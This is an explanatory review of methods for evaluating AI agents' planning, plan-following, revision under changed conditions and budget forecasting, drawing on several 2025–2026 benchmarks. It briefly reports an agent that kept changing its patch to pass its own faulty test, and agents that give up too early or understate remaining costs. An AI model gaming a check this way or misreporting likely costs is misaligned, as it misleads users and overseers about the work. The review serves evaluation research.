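Jia and colleagues tested six of the judges, all except the one for goal fulfilment, on 59 transcripts of a research agent in which people had marked 281 errors. Together the six found 95% of the errors and cited the right place in the transcript for 86%. A single judge that had to look for every kind of error found 55% and located 49% at best. The comparison somewhat favours the six, since an error counted as found if any of them caught it, and six readings of a transcript take more compute than one. When scores were grouped into three bands, the judges agreed with a human annotator 73% of the time on average.

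There is much less evidence for the plan-quality judge, because only 14 of the 281 errors were faults in a plan. The judge caught ten of them, but only 37% of its flags matched the human labels. Jia and colleagues suspect the true figure is higher, because the annotators overlooked some real errors. This judge was also the least consistent when it scored the same transcripts repeatedly, with an agreement of 0.63 (1 is perfect). Automatic rewriting of its instructions raised that to 0.81.

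A more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports on a judge that agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. So there is good evidence that Agent GPA can find errors in a run, but rather little that it can rank plans. Plan quality is also only weakly linked to success, so even a reliable score for it would be a poor predictor of whether an agent succeeds.

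### Fluent detail, and several good plans

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* lists a preference for longer answers among the documented biases of model judges. This bias is a particular problem with plans, because extra detail can be either useful or padding. Agent GPA's instructions warn against excessive wordiness, but they also include an example of a faulty seven-step research plan whose only stated defect is that it names no tools. A judge that learns from this example may reward a plan for naming a tool at every step, even if the tools are poorly chosen.

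Judges are also lenient. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), they answered yes-or-no questions about plans for research projects, and every model tested wrongly answered yes more often than it wrongly answered no. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) compared the average score from three judges with human ratings on eight aspects of a plan. The scores matched exactly in at least 60% of cases for every aspect except physical plausibility and effectiveness, the two closest to whether the plan would work.

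People don't always agree either. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested agents that explain the inner workings of neural networks, and had people and models score the agents' plans for checking their explanations. Agreement between people and models was 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human annotators also agreed less with one another on this measure, and the paper left it out of its official results. A better judge model won't solve the problem when people disagree about what makes a plan sound.

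An evaluator can test whether a judge favors detail for its own sake by padding one copy of a plan with sentences that add nothing and removing an essential step from another. If the padded copy scores higher than the original, or the copy with the missing step scores the same, the judge is responding to style.

A reference answer makes judges more accurate. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human labels on 92% of 720 samples with a reference answer and 81% without one. But a judge with a reference answer may penalise other good plans. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) matches agents' plans to human plans step by step. A human step that the agent left out is "missing". An agent's step with no human counterpart is "unmatched", and the paper treats these as redundant or irrelevant. An agent that found an equally good route through a different part of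 the website would be marked as having both missing and unmatched steps.

A list of subgoals leaves the agent more freedom, because it specifies what the agent must achieve but not how. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) used such lists as grading notes, and its judge reached a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 with human raters. Those figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement. A judge could assess a plan similarly, by checking whether it would achieve each subgoal.

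### What makes a good division of work

A long task, or one for several workers, also needs a decomposition, meaning a division into subtasks with an order and dependencies. Together, the subtasks must cover the goal. The scoring guide in *HierFlow* (2026), a system that designs workflows for agents, requires the subtasks to explicitly address every essential part of the request and leave no necessary step implicit. For example, if an agent divides the task of booking a trip into "find flights" and "find hotels", the workers can complete both subtasks perfectly and the trip will still not be booked, because neither subtask includes making the bookings.

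A missing dependency between subtasks lets a worker start before its inputs exist, while an unnecessary one makes a worker wait for something it doesn't need. *ASTRA* (2026), a method for generating training tasks for agents, uses a language model to check that each listed dependency is necessary. This check doesn't find missing dependencies, so the evaluator has to look for them separately.

Each worker also needs a subtask it can finish with its own tools, information and budget. *HierFlow* penalizes subtasks that are too coarse or too fragmented, and those with unclear responsibilities. The right size depends on the worker, so a subtask that suits a strong model may be too large for a weak one.

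Finally, each part must be checkable before other work builds on it. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the example of a program that sends a database far too many queries. It divides the repair into four weighted parts: find the cause (0.25), make a fix that reduces the queries (0.35), keep the data intact (0.20) and pass the existing tests (0.20). A query counter can check the second part, and a comparison of the data can check the third. A subtask such as "improve the database code" would be too vague to check because it doesn't specify a measurable result.

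Some researchers turn these criteria into formulas. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, defines coverage as the share of requirements that the subtasks cover, with a target above 0.90. Because every requirement counts equally, a decomposition that covers 19 of 20 passes with 0.95, even if the missing one is essential, such as payment. *ASTRA* averages four scores, for dependencies, size of parts, order and completeness, so a division that fails on completeness could still get 0.75. It would be better to require completeness and correct dependencies for a pass, and to grade only the rest.

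Dividing a task into more subtasks is not always better. *OrchestraBench* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 sums made of three operations and compared its divisions with a three-part reference. The model scored 1.00, recovering all the reference parts, when instructed to decompose the sums, and 0.37 when it solved them in a single step. Both methods always produced the right answer, so the lower score reflects the lack of a division that was not needed. Dividing can also use many more tokens. On a set of school mathematics problems, *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) measured 92.3% accuracy for a method that plans subtasks and then executes them, and 93.2% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which used about a sixth of the tokens.

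### A worked example

The timing of a division is easier to judge than its content, because it comes down to arithmetic. Take a job with five parts:

| Part | Hours | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | nothing |
| B | 2 | nothing |
| C | 4 | A and B |
| D | 3 | B |
| E | 2 | C and D |

The total work is 1 + 2 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 12 hours, which is how long one worker would need. The longest chain of dependent parts is B, C, E, at 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 hours. However many workers there are, these three parts have to follow one another, so the job can't take less than 8 hours. The largest possible gain over a single worker is therefore 12 / 8 = 1.5 times. More generally, n workers need at least

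max(longest chain, total work / n)

For two workers this is max(8, 6) = 8 hours. The limit is not always reachable, but here two workers do reach it.

To score an agent's schedule, the evaluator works much like a plan validator. Every part must appear once, no worker may do two parts at the same time, and no part may start before the parts it depends on have finished. If the schedule passes, its score is the best possible time divided by its own. Here are three schedules for two workers, with the start and end of each part in hours:

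| Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Finish | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B 0–2, C 2–6, E 6–8 | A 0–1, D 2–5 | 8 | 8/8 = 1.00 |
| A 0–1, B 1–3, C 3–7, E 7–9 | D 3–6 | 9 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| A 0–1, C 1–5, E 5–7 | B 0–2, D 2–5 | 7 | invalid |

The agent that wrote the second schedule lost an hour by putting A before B on the same worker while the other was idle. In the third schedule, which appears to be the fastest, C starts an hour before B has finished. An evaluator can detect this error from the finishing time alone, because 7 hours is below the minimum of 8.

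In the first schedule, either A or D could start an hour later without affecting the finish, but any delay to B, C or E delays the whole job. An agent with one fast worker and one slow one should therefore give B, C and E to the fast one.

A third worker would save no time. Two workers on call for 8 hours are paid for 16 hours in total to do 12 hours of work, so they are busy 75% of the time. With three workers, that falls to 50%. An evaluator who scores only the finishing time would rate both teams the same, so the score should include the cost of the workers.

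Simpler measures can miss how dependencies limit the gain from parallel work. *EffGen* defines parallelism as the share of subtasks that don't depend on any other, which is 2 of 5, or 0.4, in this example. If D also had to wait for C, the share would still be 0.4, but the longest chain would grow to 11 hours and the largest possible gain would shrink to about 1.09 times.

A perfect score for the schedule does not prove that the division was good, because the 8-hour minimum depends on the division. Suppose that C could be split into two independent halves of 2 hours each. The longest chain would then be B, D, E, at 7 hours, and three workers could finish in that time, while two would still need 8 hours. An agent that never considered the split would get 1.00 for its schedule and miss the faster solution. The evaluator therefore has to compare divisions of the job as well as schedules for a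 single division.

The hours are also only estimates. If D takes 6 hours instead of 3, the first schedule finishes at hour 10. Dividing 8 by 10 would give it a score of 0.80, although no other order of work would have been faster. To judge the schedule as a plan, the evaluator should use the estimates the agent had when it made the schedule. If the agent produced those estimates itself, the evaluator should score their accuracy separately.

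## Does the agent follow its plan, and change it when it should?

An agent can write a good plan and then ignore it, or keep following a plan after an unexpected obstacle has made it useless. An evaluator has to find out what the agent did with its plan before crediting or blaming the plan for a result.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, by Subba Reddy Oota and colleagues (September 2026), ran the same models on the same tasks in three ways. In the first, the agent has no stated plan and works in a loop called ReAct, in which it reasons, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. In the second, the model writes a plan first, and the plan stays in its instructions while the same loop runs, but nothing forces the agent to follow it. In the third, the model names the type of plan it wants, and software built for that type controls the run, for example by handing out one step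 at a time.

There are four types, which the researchers call planning modes:

- **Predefined**: the agent writes all the steps in advance and never changes them.
- **Sequential**: it carries out one step at a time and may revise the rest after each result.
- **Hierarchical**: it splits the task into subgoals, splits those further and passes the pieces to workers.
- **Search**: it writes up to four competing plans, tries each from a fresh start and keeps the attempt that a model judge rates highest.

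The tasks were 134 household chores in ALFWorld (a home simulated in text), 1,341 website tasks from Mind2Web, another 204 from WebArena, and 500 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. None is among the strongest models of 2026, so the comparisons between conditions matter more than the success rates.

### How often the declared order survived

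To check the second condition, Oota and colleagues wrote a program that compares each plan with the transcript. It ignores parts of the plan that don't describe an action and matches the remaining steps to what the agent did. A run passes if every step appears in the declared order, with any number of extra actions in between. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the three models.

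| | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three tests, but Gemma-4-26B managed only 12% on SWE-bench Verified.

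Agents followed longer plans in full less often, partly because each added step is another chance to deviate. If each step had an 80% chance of appearing in its place, agents would follow a five-step plan in full 33% of the time and a ten-step plan 11% of the time. The decline is therefore weak evidence that agents follow their plans less closely as a run goes on. The rate was especially low for hierarchical plans on ALFWorld, at 1–11%, but these plans were also about twice as long as the sequential ones.

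An agent can fail the check without ignoring its plan. It fails if it runs out of its 24 permitted actions halfway through, or if it chooses the sequential mode, which explicitly allows revision, and then revises its plan. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose that mode for most of the household tasks.

One of the printed examples shows how hard it is to interpret a departure from a plan, because the agent departed from its first plan twice and only the second departure was a mistake. The agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the bin. It had written one plan for a tomato in the fridge and another for a tomato on the countertop. It opened the fridge, then sensibly switched to the countertop and took the tomato from there. Then it spent 16 actions putting the tomato into the microwave, taking it out, and opening and closing the door, and never reached the bin.

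People also find such cases hard to judge. Two annotators agreed on 71% of 100 household runs, a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35. The program agreed with each annotator about as well, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. The program is roughly as reliable as a person, but the exact percentages in the table are not very trustworthy.

Oota and colleagues did not apply the check to the third condition because its software hands out the steps in order. But the agent may not carry out a step it is given. In three of the four modes on ALFWorld, the instructions call the step or plan a "HINT" and tell the agent to ignore it if the task needs something else. The third condition therefore preserves the plan's structure more reliably than its content.

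### Partial credit for following a plan

A pass-or-fail check treats one skipped step the same as an abandoned plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) instead used a graded score to study 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software. Its standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. Because the scaffold supplies this plan, the score measures how closely the agent follows an instruction rather than a plan of its own.

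The score has three parts. Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run. Order is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of work that the plan does not mention. The overall score is

(coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one run, the agent began reproducing the bug at its first action and didn't look for the relevant code until its fifth. It then moved on to patching and validation, but didn't fix the bug. Coverage and fidelity were 1, order was 3/4, and the overall score was 0.91. Another agent found some code, patched it and stopped, also without fixing its bug. Its coverage and order were both 2/4, and its overall score was 0.63, which is high for an agent that skipped half the plan.

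Higher adherence scores were associated with success for two of the four models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. There was no clear link for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 mini tended to follow the plan more closely in the runs it failed, although that difference could be chance. Liu and colleagues explain that GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs and kept to the plan on hard ones. An evaluator who compared only adherence and success might conclude that following the plan harmed this model, when the difficulty of the bugs explains both the closer adherence and the failures.

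Completing a plan is also different from following its steps in order. In a study by Oota and colleagues, the hierarchical mode had the highest success rate of the four modes, at 44%, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on SWE-bench Verified. But in the one round of runs for which they report completion, the agent finished an average of only two of its nearly 14 planned steps, and it completed the whole plan in 0.5% of runs. Many of the planned steps were evidently unnecessary.

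### Forced dispatch

When an agent picks a type of plan and fails, the fault may lie in the choice or in what followed. To separate the two, Oota and colleagues used forced dispatch: they ran every mode on every task, whatever the model would have chosen. Here is an invented example with five tasks, where 1 means success:

| Task | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search | Model's choice |
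|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Sequential |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Sequential |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Hierarchical |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Sequential |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Search |

The model's choices succeed on tasks 1 and 4, a success rate of 40%. Using search every time would have given 60%, the best result for any fixed mode. A perfect chooser would have reached 80%, because at least one mode solves each of the first four tasks. The model chose the wrong mode on tasks 2 and 3, and no mode solves task 5.

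Letting the models choose a mode for each task did worse than always using the best single mode in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The researchers also shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, without changing how often it chose each mode. In all ten combinations they report, success after shuffling was about the same as with the model's actual choices. The models favoured certain modes but showed no reliable sign of matching the mode to the task.

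The perfect chooser's score overstates the benefit of choosing well, because it gives every task four chances to succeed. With Gemma-4-26B on ALFWorld, the best fixed mode solved 60% of the tasks and the perfect chooser solved 84%. But three attempts with the same fixed mode solved 81%, so most of the apparent benefit came from trying again.

Forced dispatch also tests only the choice of mode. The model still writes the plan, so if all four modes fail, the cause may be bad plans or bad execution. To tell which, the evaluator has to supply a plan known to be good.

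### Do better plans succeed more often?

Oota and colleagues also had a model judge score the plans from 0 to 3, much as in Agent GPA, without showing it the execution. On the household tasks, the correlation between a plan's score and success ranged from −0.06 to 0.18, depending on the model, the mode and the round of runs. Even a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in success. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plans averaged 2.84 both in the sequential mode and when placed in the instructions of the simple loop, but the agent succeeded 64% of the time in the first case and 48% in the second.

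This supports scoring only outcomes. If a plan's score barely predicts success, an evaluator could save the cost of the judge by counting completed tasks instead.

The correlation of 0.18 may be low because the judge is too crude. An inconsistent judge weakens any correlation, and a standard correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the judge's consistency. Jia and colleagues measured a consistency of 0.63 for their own plan-quality judge. If this judge was similar, the corrected correlation would be 0.18 / √0.63, or about 0.23. That is still weak, so inconsistency alone doesn't explain the low correlation.

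The narrow range of plans is a better explanation for the weak correlation between plan scores and success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average scores were all between 2.5 and 2.9 out of 3, which leaves little difference between plans to affect success. The highest correlations came from Qwen3.6-35B's search plans, which also had the lowest average score, 1.94. The household tasks limit how much plans can differ, since the agent starts with no information about where anything is. Most plans for washing a mug will include finding the mug, taking it to the sink and cleaning it, and the judge has no way to check which guess about the mug's location is right.

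Changing the plan and measuring the effect is a stronger test than correlating scores. Liu and colleagues did this with eight versions of SWE-agent's instructions. All four models fixed fewer bugs when given no plan and improved when the scaffold repeated the standard plan every five steps. Removing just the reproduction or validation phase often did more harm than removing the whole plan. But part of that harm had little to do with planning. Without the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in 349 runs, which led to repeated errors until the run ended.

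So plans can affect results even when a judge's score does not predict those results. The weak correlation is still a good reason to measure success directly instead of relying on such a score.

### From 48% to 92%

Oota and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 48% of the household tasks when it had a plan in its instructions and 92% when software enforced the plan's structure. The 92% comes from using search on every task, and search made an average of 3.3 attempts with this model. To control for the extra attempts, they also had the simple loop make three attempts and the same kind of judge pick one.

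| Household tasks solved | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| No plan, one attempt | 44% | 54% |
| Plan in the instructions | 48% | 54% |
| No plan, judge picks from three attempts | 53% | 66% |
| No plan, at least one success in three attempts | 60% | 76% |
| Mode chosen by the model | 72% | 67% |
| Hierarchical mode on every task | 84% | 71% |
| Search mode on every task | 92% | 80% |

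For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, search beat a single attempt without a plan by 48 percentage points, and extra attempts explain less than half of that gain. Making three attempts gained 9 points when the judge picked one of them, and 16 when any success counted. The hierarchical mode, which does not try competing plans, reached 84%.

For Qwen3.6-35B, extra attempts could account for much more of search's gain. Search scored 26 points higher than a single attempt, while three attempts gained 13 points when the judge picked among them and 22 with a perfect picker. On SWE-bench Verified, three attempts with the judge slightly outperformed search for both models.

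Even for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rest of the gain is not due only to following a plan. The hierarchical and search modes generally used more tokens than the simple loop, so the modes were not compared at equal token budgets. But on ALFWorld, search solved more tasks than the hierarchical mode with fewer tokens, so token use can't explain everything. The hierarchical software also shows each worker the original task and its place in the plan, which may help in the same way as the reminders in SWE-agent.

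Reaching 92% also requires somebody to know in advance which mode suits the test. When the model chose the mode itself, it reached 72%, which is still a large improvement on 48% and is the fairer figure for an agent that has to choose its own way of planning.

### Supplying the plan

Sinha and colleagues isolated execution by giving models a plan so simple that it left them nothing to decide. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, by Aghzal, Stein and Yao (March 2026), did something similar on live websites. For 104 tasks, experts had noted the states an agent must pass through. A model turned these notes into short plans, which the researchers corrected by hand.

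With these plans, GPT-5 nano completed every subgoal in 38.5% of cases and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. Most failures therefore happened even though the agent had a sensible plan. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and when it tried to open an address directly, the page did not exist 32% of the time.

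The success rate is only a rough measure of execution. A model judge decided whether each task had succeeded, and Aghzal, Stein and Yao agreed with it in 43 of the 50 cases they checked. A plan that suits a person may also leave out something the agent needs, such as which menu contains the list of shops. All three models were small and inexpensive, so stronger models may carry out plans more successfully.

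### When a revised plan is better

The same study tested how agents revise their plans. If an agent failed at a subgoal after several tries, it had to decide whether its plan could be saved. It then either replanned the remaining steps from the last completed subgoal or started again with a new plan. Each agent could revise its plan once. The researchers measured how well the plans matched the human ones before and after revision, and how many subgoals and tasks the agent completed.

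The revised plans matched the human steps less closely, but GPT-5 nano completed substantially more subgoals and tasks after revising. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. For plans in ordinary language, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. For plans in the formal language PDDL, it fell from 67.7% to 59.0%, and the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%.

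Some of the steps may be missing because the instructions told an agent continuing its old plan to list only the remaining steps. Comparing that list with the full human plan can then count finished steps as omissions. Aghzal, Stein and Yao conclude that exploring the site led to plans that the agent could carry out more easily. That is plausible, but revision also gave the agent a second attempt, and they don't report a control in which it retried the original plan. Without one, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new plan.

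Never revising its plan doesn't make an agent more reliable. Liu and colleagues found bugs that a model fixed only when it had no plan. With the standard plan, the model wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and patched the code correctly, although it may have remembered the fix from its training data.

Freedom to revise the plan helps on some tasks but not on others. In the forced-dispatch results, the sequential mode beat the predefined mode for all three models on the household tasks, where the agent discovers the locations of objects as it goes. But on SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-35B fixed 30% of the bugs with a fixed plan and 24% with one it could revise. Whether the agent had a good reason to revise therefore matters more than how often it revised its plan or followed it.

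### Changing the conditions

An evaluator can give the agent a reason to change its plan by changing something the plan depends on. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) automates this for command-line tasks. Its system takes a successful run, looks for an assumption the run relied on but the task never stated, and makes that assumption false. For instance, if the agent saved its work in a certain folder, the system may make that folder read-only. The goal stays the same, and the agent gets no warning. The system keeps a changed task only if the original solution now fails and an adapted one works.

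On one set of 140 tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% under familiar conditions to 74.5% under changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash under familiar conditions (94.5% versus 89.4%) but clearly worse under changed ones (61.9% versus 74.2%). GPT-5.5 has an advantage in this test because it also built the changed tasks, and the system kept only those that GPT-5.5 could solve at least once.

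A changed task may also be harder even for an agent that understands the change. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a third version that describes the change but not how to deal with it. Suppose an agent solves 80% of the original tasks, 50% of the changed ones and 65% when told about the change. The description recovered 15 of the 30 points it lost, so half the loss came from not working out what had changed. In the actual tests, describing the change recovered a substantial part of the loss. Yet the transcripts show that agents that weren't told about the change had often seen evidence of it. The weaker ones tended to repeat the failed approach and give up early.

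These changes are in place from the start of the run, but other tests alter the conditions or reveal new ones while the agent works. *AdaPlanBench* gradually reveals constraints from the user and the surroundings during household tasks. Agents often began with plausible plans but had trouble revising them as constraints accumulated, especially the user's. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) uses hidden rules that drift over time, so an agent has to notice when something it learned earlier is no longer true. Current agents showed limited ability to notice this, even in these simplified settings.

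A test of this kind also needs runs in which the agent should keep its plan. Otherwise, an agent that changes its plan constantly will look adaptable. Imagine an agent that arranges a business trip and has decided to take the nine o'clock train. The evaluator runs three versions of the task, with these invented results:

| Runs in which the agent changed its plan | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
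| Nothing happens | 4% | 45% |
| A different train sells out | 6% | 52% |
| The nine o'clock train sells out | 81% | 90% |

If we tested only the third version, agent B would look slightly better than agent A. The other two versions show that agent B changes its plan about half the time when it doesn't need to. An irrelevant event raises agent B's rate of plan changes by 7 points, and a relevant event raises it by 45. For agent A, the increases are 2 and 77 points.

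If an agent still planned to take the nine o'clock train after it sold out, the evaluator should check whether the transcript contains the sold-out notice. If the agent read the notice and carried on, it failed to revise its plan. If it never looked at the timetable again, it had no evidence against the plan, and its mistake was not checking before it tried to book.

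## Does the agent know what it has left, and spend it well?

An agent with a limited budget has to forecast what the rest of its task will cost, choose what to spend on, and stop when it can no longer succeed. These are separate abilities. For example, a research agent with $10 to answer a question may expect to need $4 when it needs $12, which is a forecasting error. It may choose badly by paying for an expensive database when a free search would have found the answer. Or it may spend its last $5 after the research it bought with the first $5 showed that the question was unanswerable. The agent spends $10 in each case, so an evaluator can't tell from the total alone what went wrong.

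### Forecasting the rest of a run

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can forecast their resource use partway through a task. The paper distinguishes internal from external budgets. An agent uses up its internal budget, which is mostly tokens, by reasoning and writing. Its actions use up external budgets, which include money, time and storage space. The difference matters because a purchasing agent can commit $100,000 with a 20-token message.

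The agent first does the task with no budget limit, while the researchers record each turn and the resources it used. Then, for each turn except the last, they show the same model the recording up to that point, including the resources used so far, and ask how much more the run will need. The model gives a lower and an upper bound, or answers "impossible" if it expects that the run won't succeed within a stated budget. The researchers know how the run ended, so they can check every forecast.

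For a run that succeeded, a range that contains the true remaining amount scores

1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / true remaining amount

with a minimum of 0. A range that misses the true amount scores 0, and so does "impossible". Suppose that 1,000 tokens truly remain. The forecast 800–1,200 contains that number and is 400 wide, so it scores 1 − 400/1,000 = 0.6. The forecast 900–950 scores 0, although its upper end is only 50 tokens too low. The forecast 400–1,600 also scores 0, because it is too wide to be of use.

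This formula can reward a model for giving a narrower range than its uncertainty warrants. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance that it will need 1,000 more tokens and a 30% chance that a test will fail and it will need 1,500. A range of 1,000–1,500 would score 0.50 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, or 0.55 on average. A forecast of exactly 1,000 would average 0.70, but it would miss the 1,500-token case, which is the one a user most needs to know about. An evaluator should therefore also report the hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the true amount.

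The hit rates in Lin and colleagues' results are also safer to use than the average scores. On one puzzle, they report a hit rate of 8.8% and an average score of 0.313 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The formula can't produce both, since every miss scores 0 and no hit scores more than 1, so the average could be at most 0.088.

### A warehouse with three budgets

Three of the four test environments use token budgets: Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), questions that need several searches, and software bugs from SWE-bench. The fourth, Warehouse, has external budgets. In this simulation, the agent runs a firm that orders electronics from manufacturers, ships them to the United States and supplies five retailers. Demand follows 22 weeks of real sales at an American distributor. The agent starts with $500,000 and no stock, and each turn covers two weeks.

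Cash is tight because money goes out long before it comes back. The firm pays a 30% deposit when it orders and the other 70% when the goods are finished. If goods ordered on the first day take 35 days to make, 32 to cross the ocean and 4 to reach the retailer, who then has 30 days to pay, they bring in nothing until day 101 of a run that lasts about 154. Air freight cuts the crossing to 6 days but costs more.

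The three budgets are weeks, total spending and storage, which the researchers count in item-weeks, so storing 1,000 items for three weeks uses 3,000. More cash is always better, so no particular amount marks a run as a success. The researchers therefore gave each finished run a target for final cash and limits on the three budgets, chosen so that half the runs met them and half did not. The model has to forecast whether a run will meet its target and limits, and how much of each budget the rest of the run will use. This tests forecasts about a recording of the firm's decisions, whereas simulated businesses that run for months test the management itself.

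Warehouse also has a useful baseline, which assumes that spending will continue at its average rate so far. If the firm has spent $120,000 in 4 of 12 turns, the baseline predicts $30,000 for each of the other eight, or $240,000 in total. The models mostly beat this baseline on storage, but the results were mixed on total spending, where it was often as good as the model's forecast.

### Too optimistic, whatever the model

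Lin and colleagues tested five models, with reasoning switched off for GPT-5.2 Instant and set low for the others. On the software bugs, the model with the best forecasts was not the one that fixed the most bugs:

| Model | Bugs fixed | Forecast hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% |
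| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 6.5% |

Some of the misses are unavoidable, because the cost of the same solution can vary widely between runs, as it did in the Erdős test.

However, the misses were too consistent in direction to be explained by chance. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Weaker models were more optimistic. Users should expect the actual cost to be higher than the forecast.

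The paper reports a correlation of about 0.35 between ability and forecasting, but it attaches this number to three different pairs of measures. In the introduction, the pair is task success and hit rate. Later it is task success and the accuracy of predicting whether a run will succeed, and later still it is hit rate and that same accuracy. Calculated from the published results, the correlation for the first pair is about 0.44 across the 15 combinations that have a success rate. Either figure supports the claim that success is a poor guide to forecasting, but neither shows that the two are unrelated.

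Training helped with part of the problem. After training on example answers from Sokoban, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly predicted whether a run would succeed in about 90% of cases, up from 25.5%. Even with further training by trial and error, the ranges it predicted for resource use contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Models trained on one environment also kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another.

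All these results come from replays, so they test how well the agent forecasts, not how it behaves under a real limit. The agent had no limit when it made the recording, and its forecasts could not affect what it did next. With a real limit, it might have taken shortcuts or checked its work less. Lin and colleagues chose replays because forecasting during a live run uses tokens, which would be mixed in with the tokens used for the task.

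An evaluator could test both together by adapting a prompt from *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), a paper on training agents to work within limits. Before each step, the agent has to write down how many tokens the step will use. Afterwards it learns how many the step used and how many remain. The evaluator could compare estimated and actual use throughout a live run. Since the prompt also tells the agent to keep to its estimate, a close match would show that the agent can limit its token use as well as predict it.

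### Stopping when the task is lost

An agent should continue a task if the chance of success multiplied by the value of success exceeds the cost of finishing, regardless of how much it has already spent. If an answer is worth $10 and finishing will cost $2, the agent should continue as long as its chance of success is above 20%, whether it has spent $1 or $50 so far.

In the replays, models predicted failure too late for this. On runs that failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was used. The predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

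Even so, the warnings had some value. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run at the model's first "impossible" would have saved between 28% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens spent on failed runs, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The results varied widely between environments. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the five models. A false alarm is an "impossible" during a run that went on to succeed.

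| | Tokens saved on failed runs | Rate of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 0–19% | 0–1.2% |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–1.5% |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 3.9–14.8% |

Warehouse accounts for 545 of the 562 false alarms and for the largest savings. But the researchers set its targets afterwards and made half of them unreachable, so its figures are weak evidence of how often early stopping would help a real business. The SWE-bench results are more encouraging for someone who runs coding agents because no model raised a false alarm, though GPT-5.2 Instant saved only 19.5% there, compared with 64% overall. The SWE-bench savings are rough estimates, since each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs.

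The percentages cover only failed runs. Suppose a company runs 100 tasks at $1 each and 60 would succeed. If early stopping saves half the cost of the 40 failures, the company saves $20, or a fifth of its bill. If it also loses three successes, it saves $6.67 for each one lost, so early stopping is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than that. The company must also subtract the cost of the forecasts from these savings.

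"Impossible" is a crude signal for this purpose, because an agent that estimates a 10% chance of success should often stop too. Asking the agent for its probability of success would let each user set a stopping threshold that suits the value of the task.

An evaluator should also check whether the agent gives up too early, because an agent that abandons every difficult task never wastes money on one it can't complete. Agents often gave up too early when they had to pay for information.

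### Choosing what to pay for

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a budget, and every action uses a set number of units. A keyword search of local documents uses 18 units, reading a document 22, a web search 70, a deep-research tool 260 and a question to a human 520. Of the 304 tasks, some need the deep-research tool, some need only a search that uses few units, and some need a stronger model. Ten have no answer, and the agent should report that after looking at the evidence.

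Each task comes with two reference runs. One follows the policy the designers consider ideal, and the other makes the mistake the task is meant to catch. For example, one question asks which comics brand appears in an album's song references. The local documents don't contain the answer (Marvel), but the research tool finds it at a total cost of 322, within the budget of 480. Another asks who introduced a fourteenth-century system of musical notation. A local document names John Kukuzelis, so the ideal run skips the research tool and costs 82. Using the tool raises the cost to 364, far over the budget of 90.

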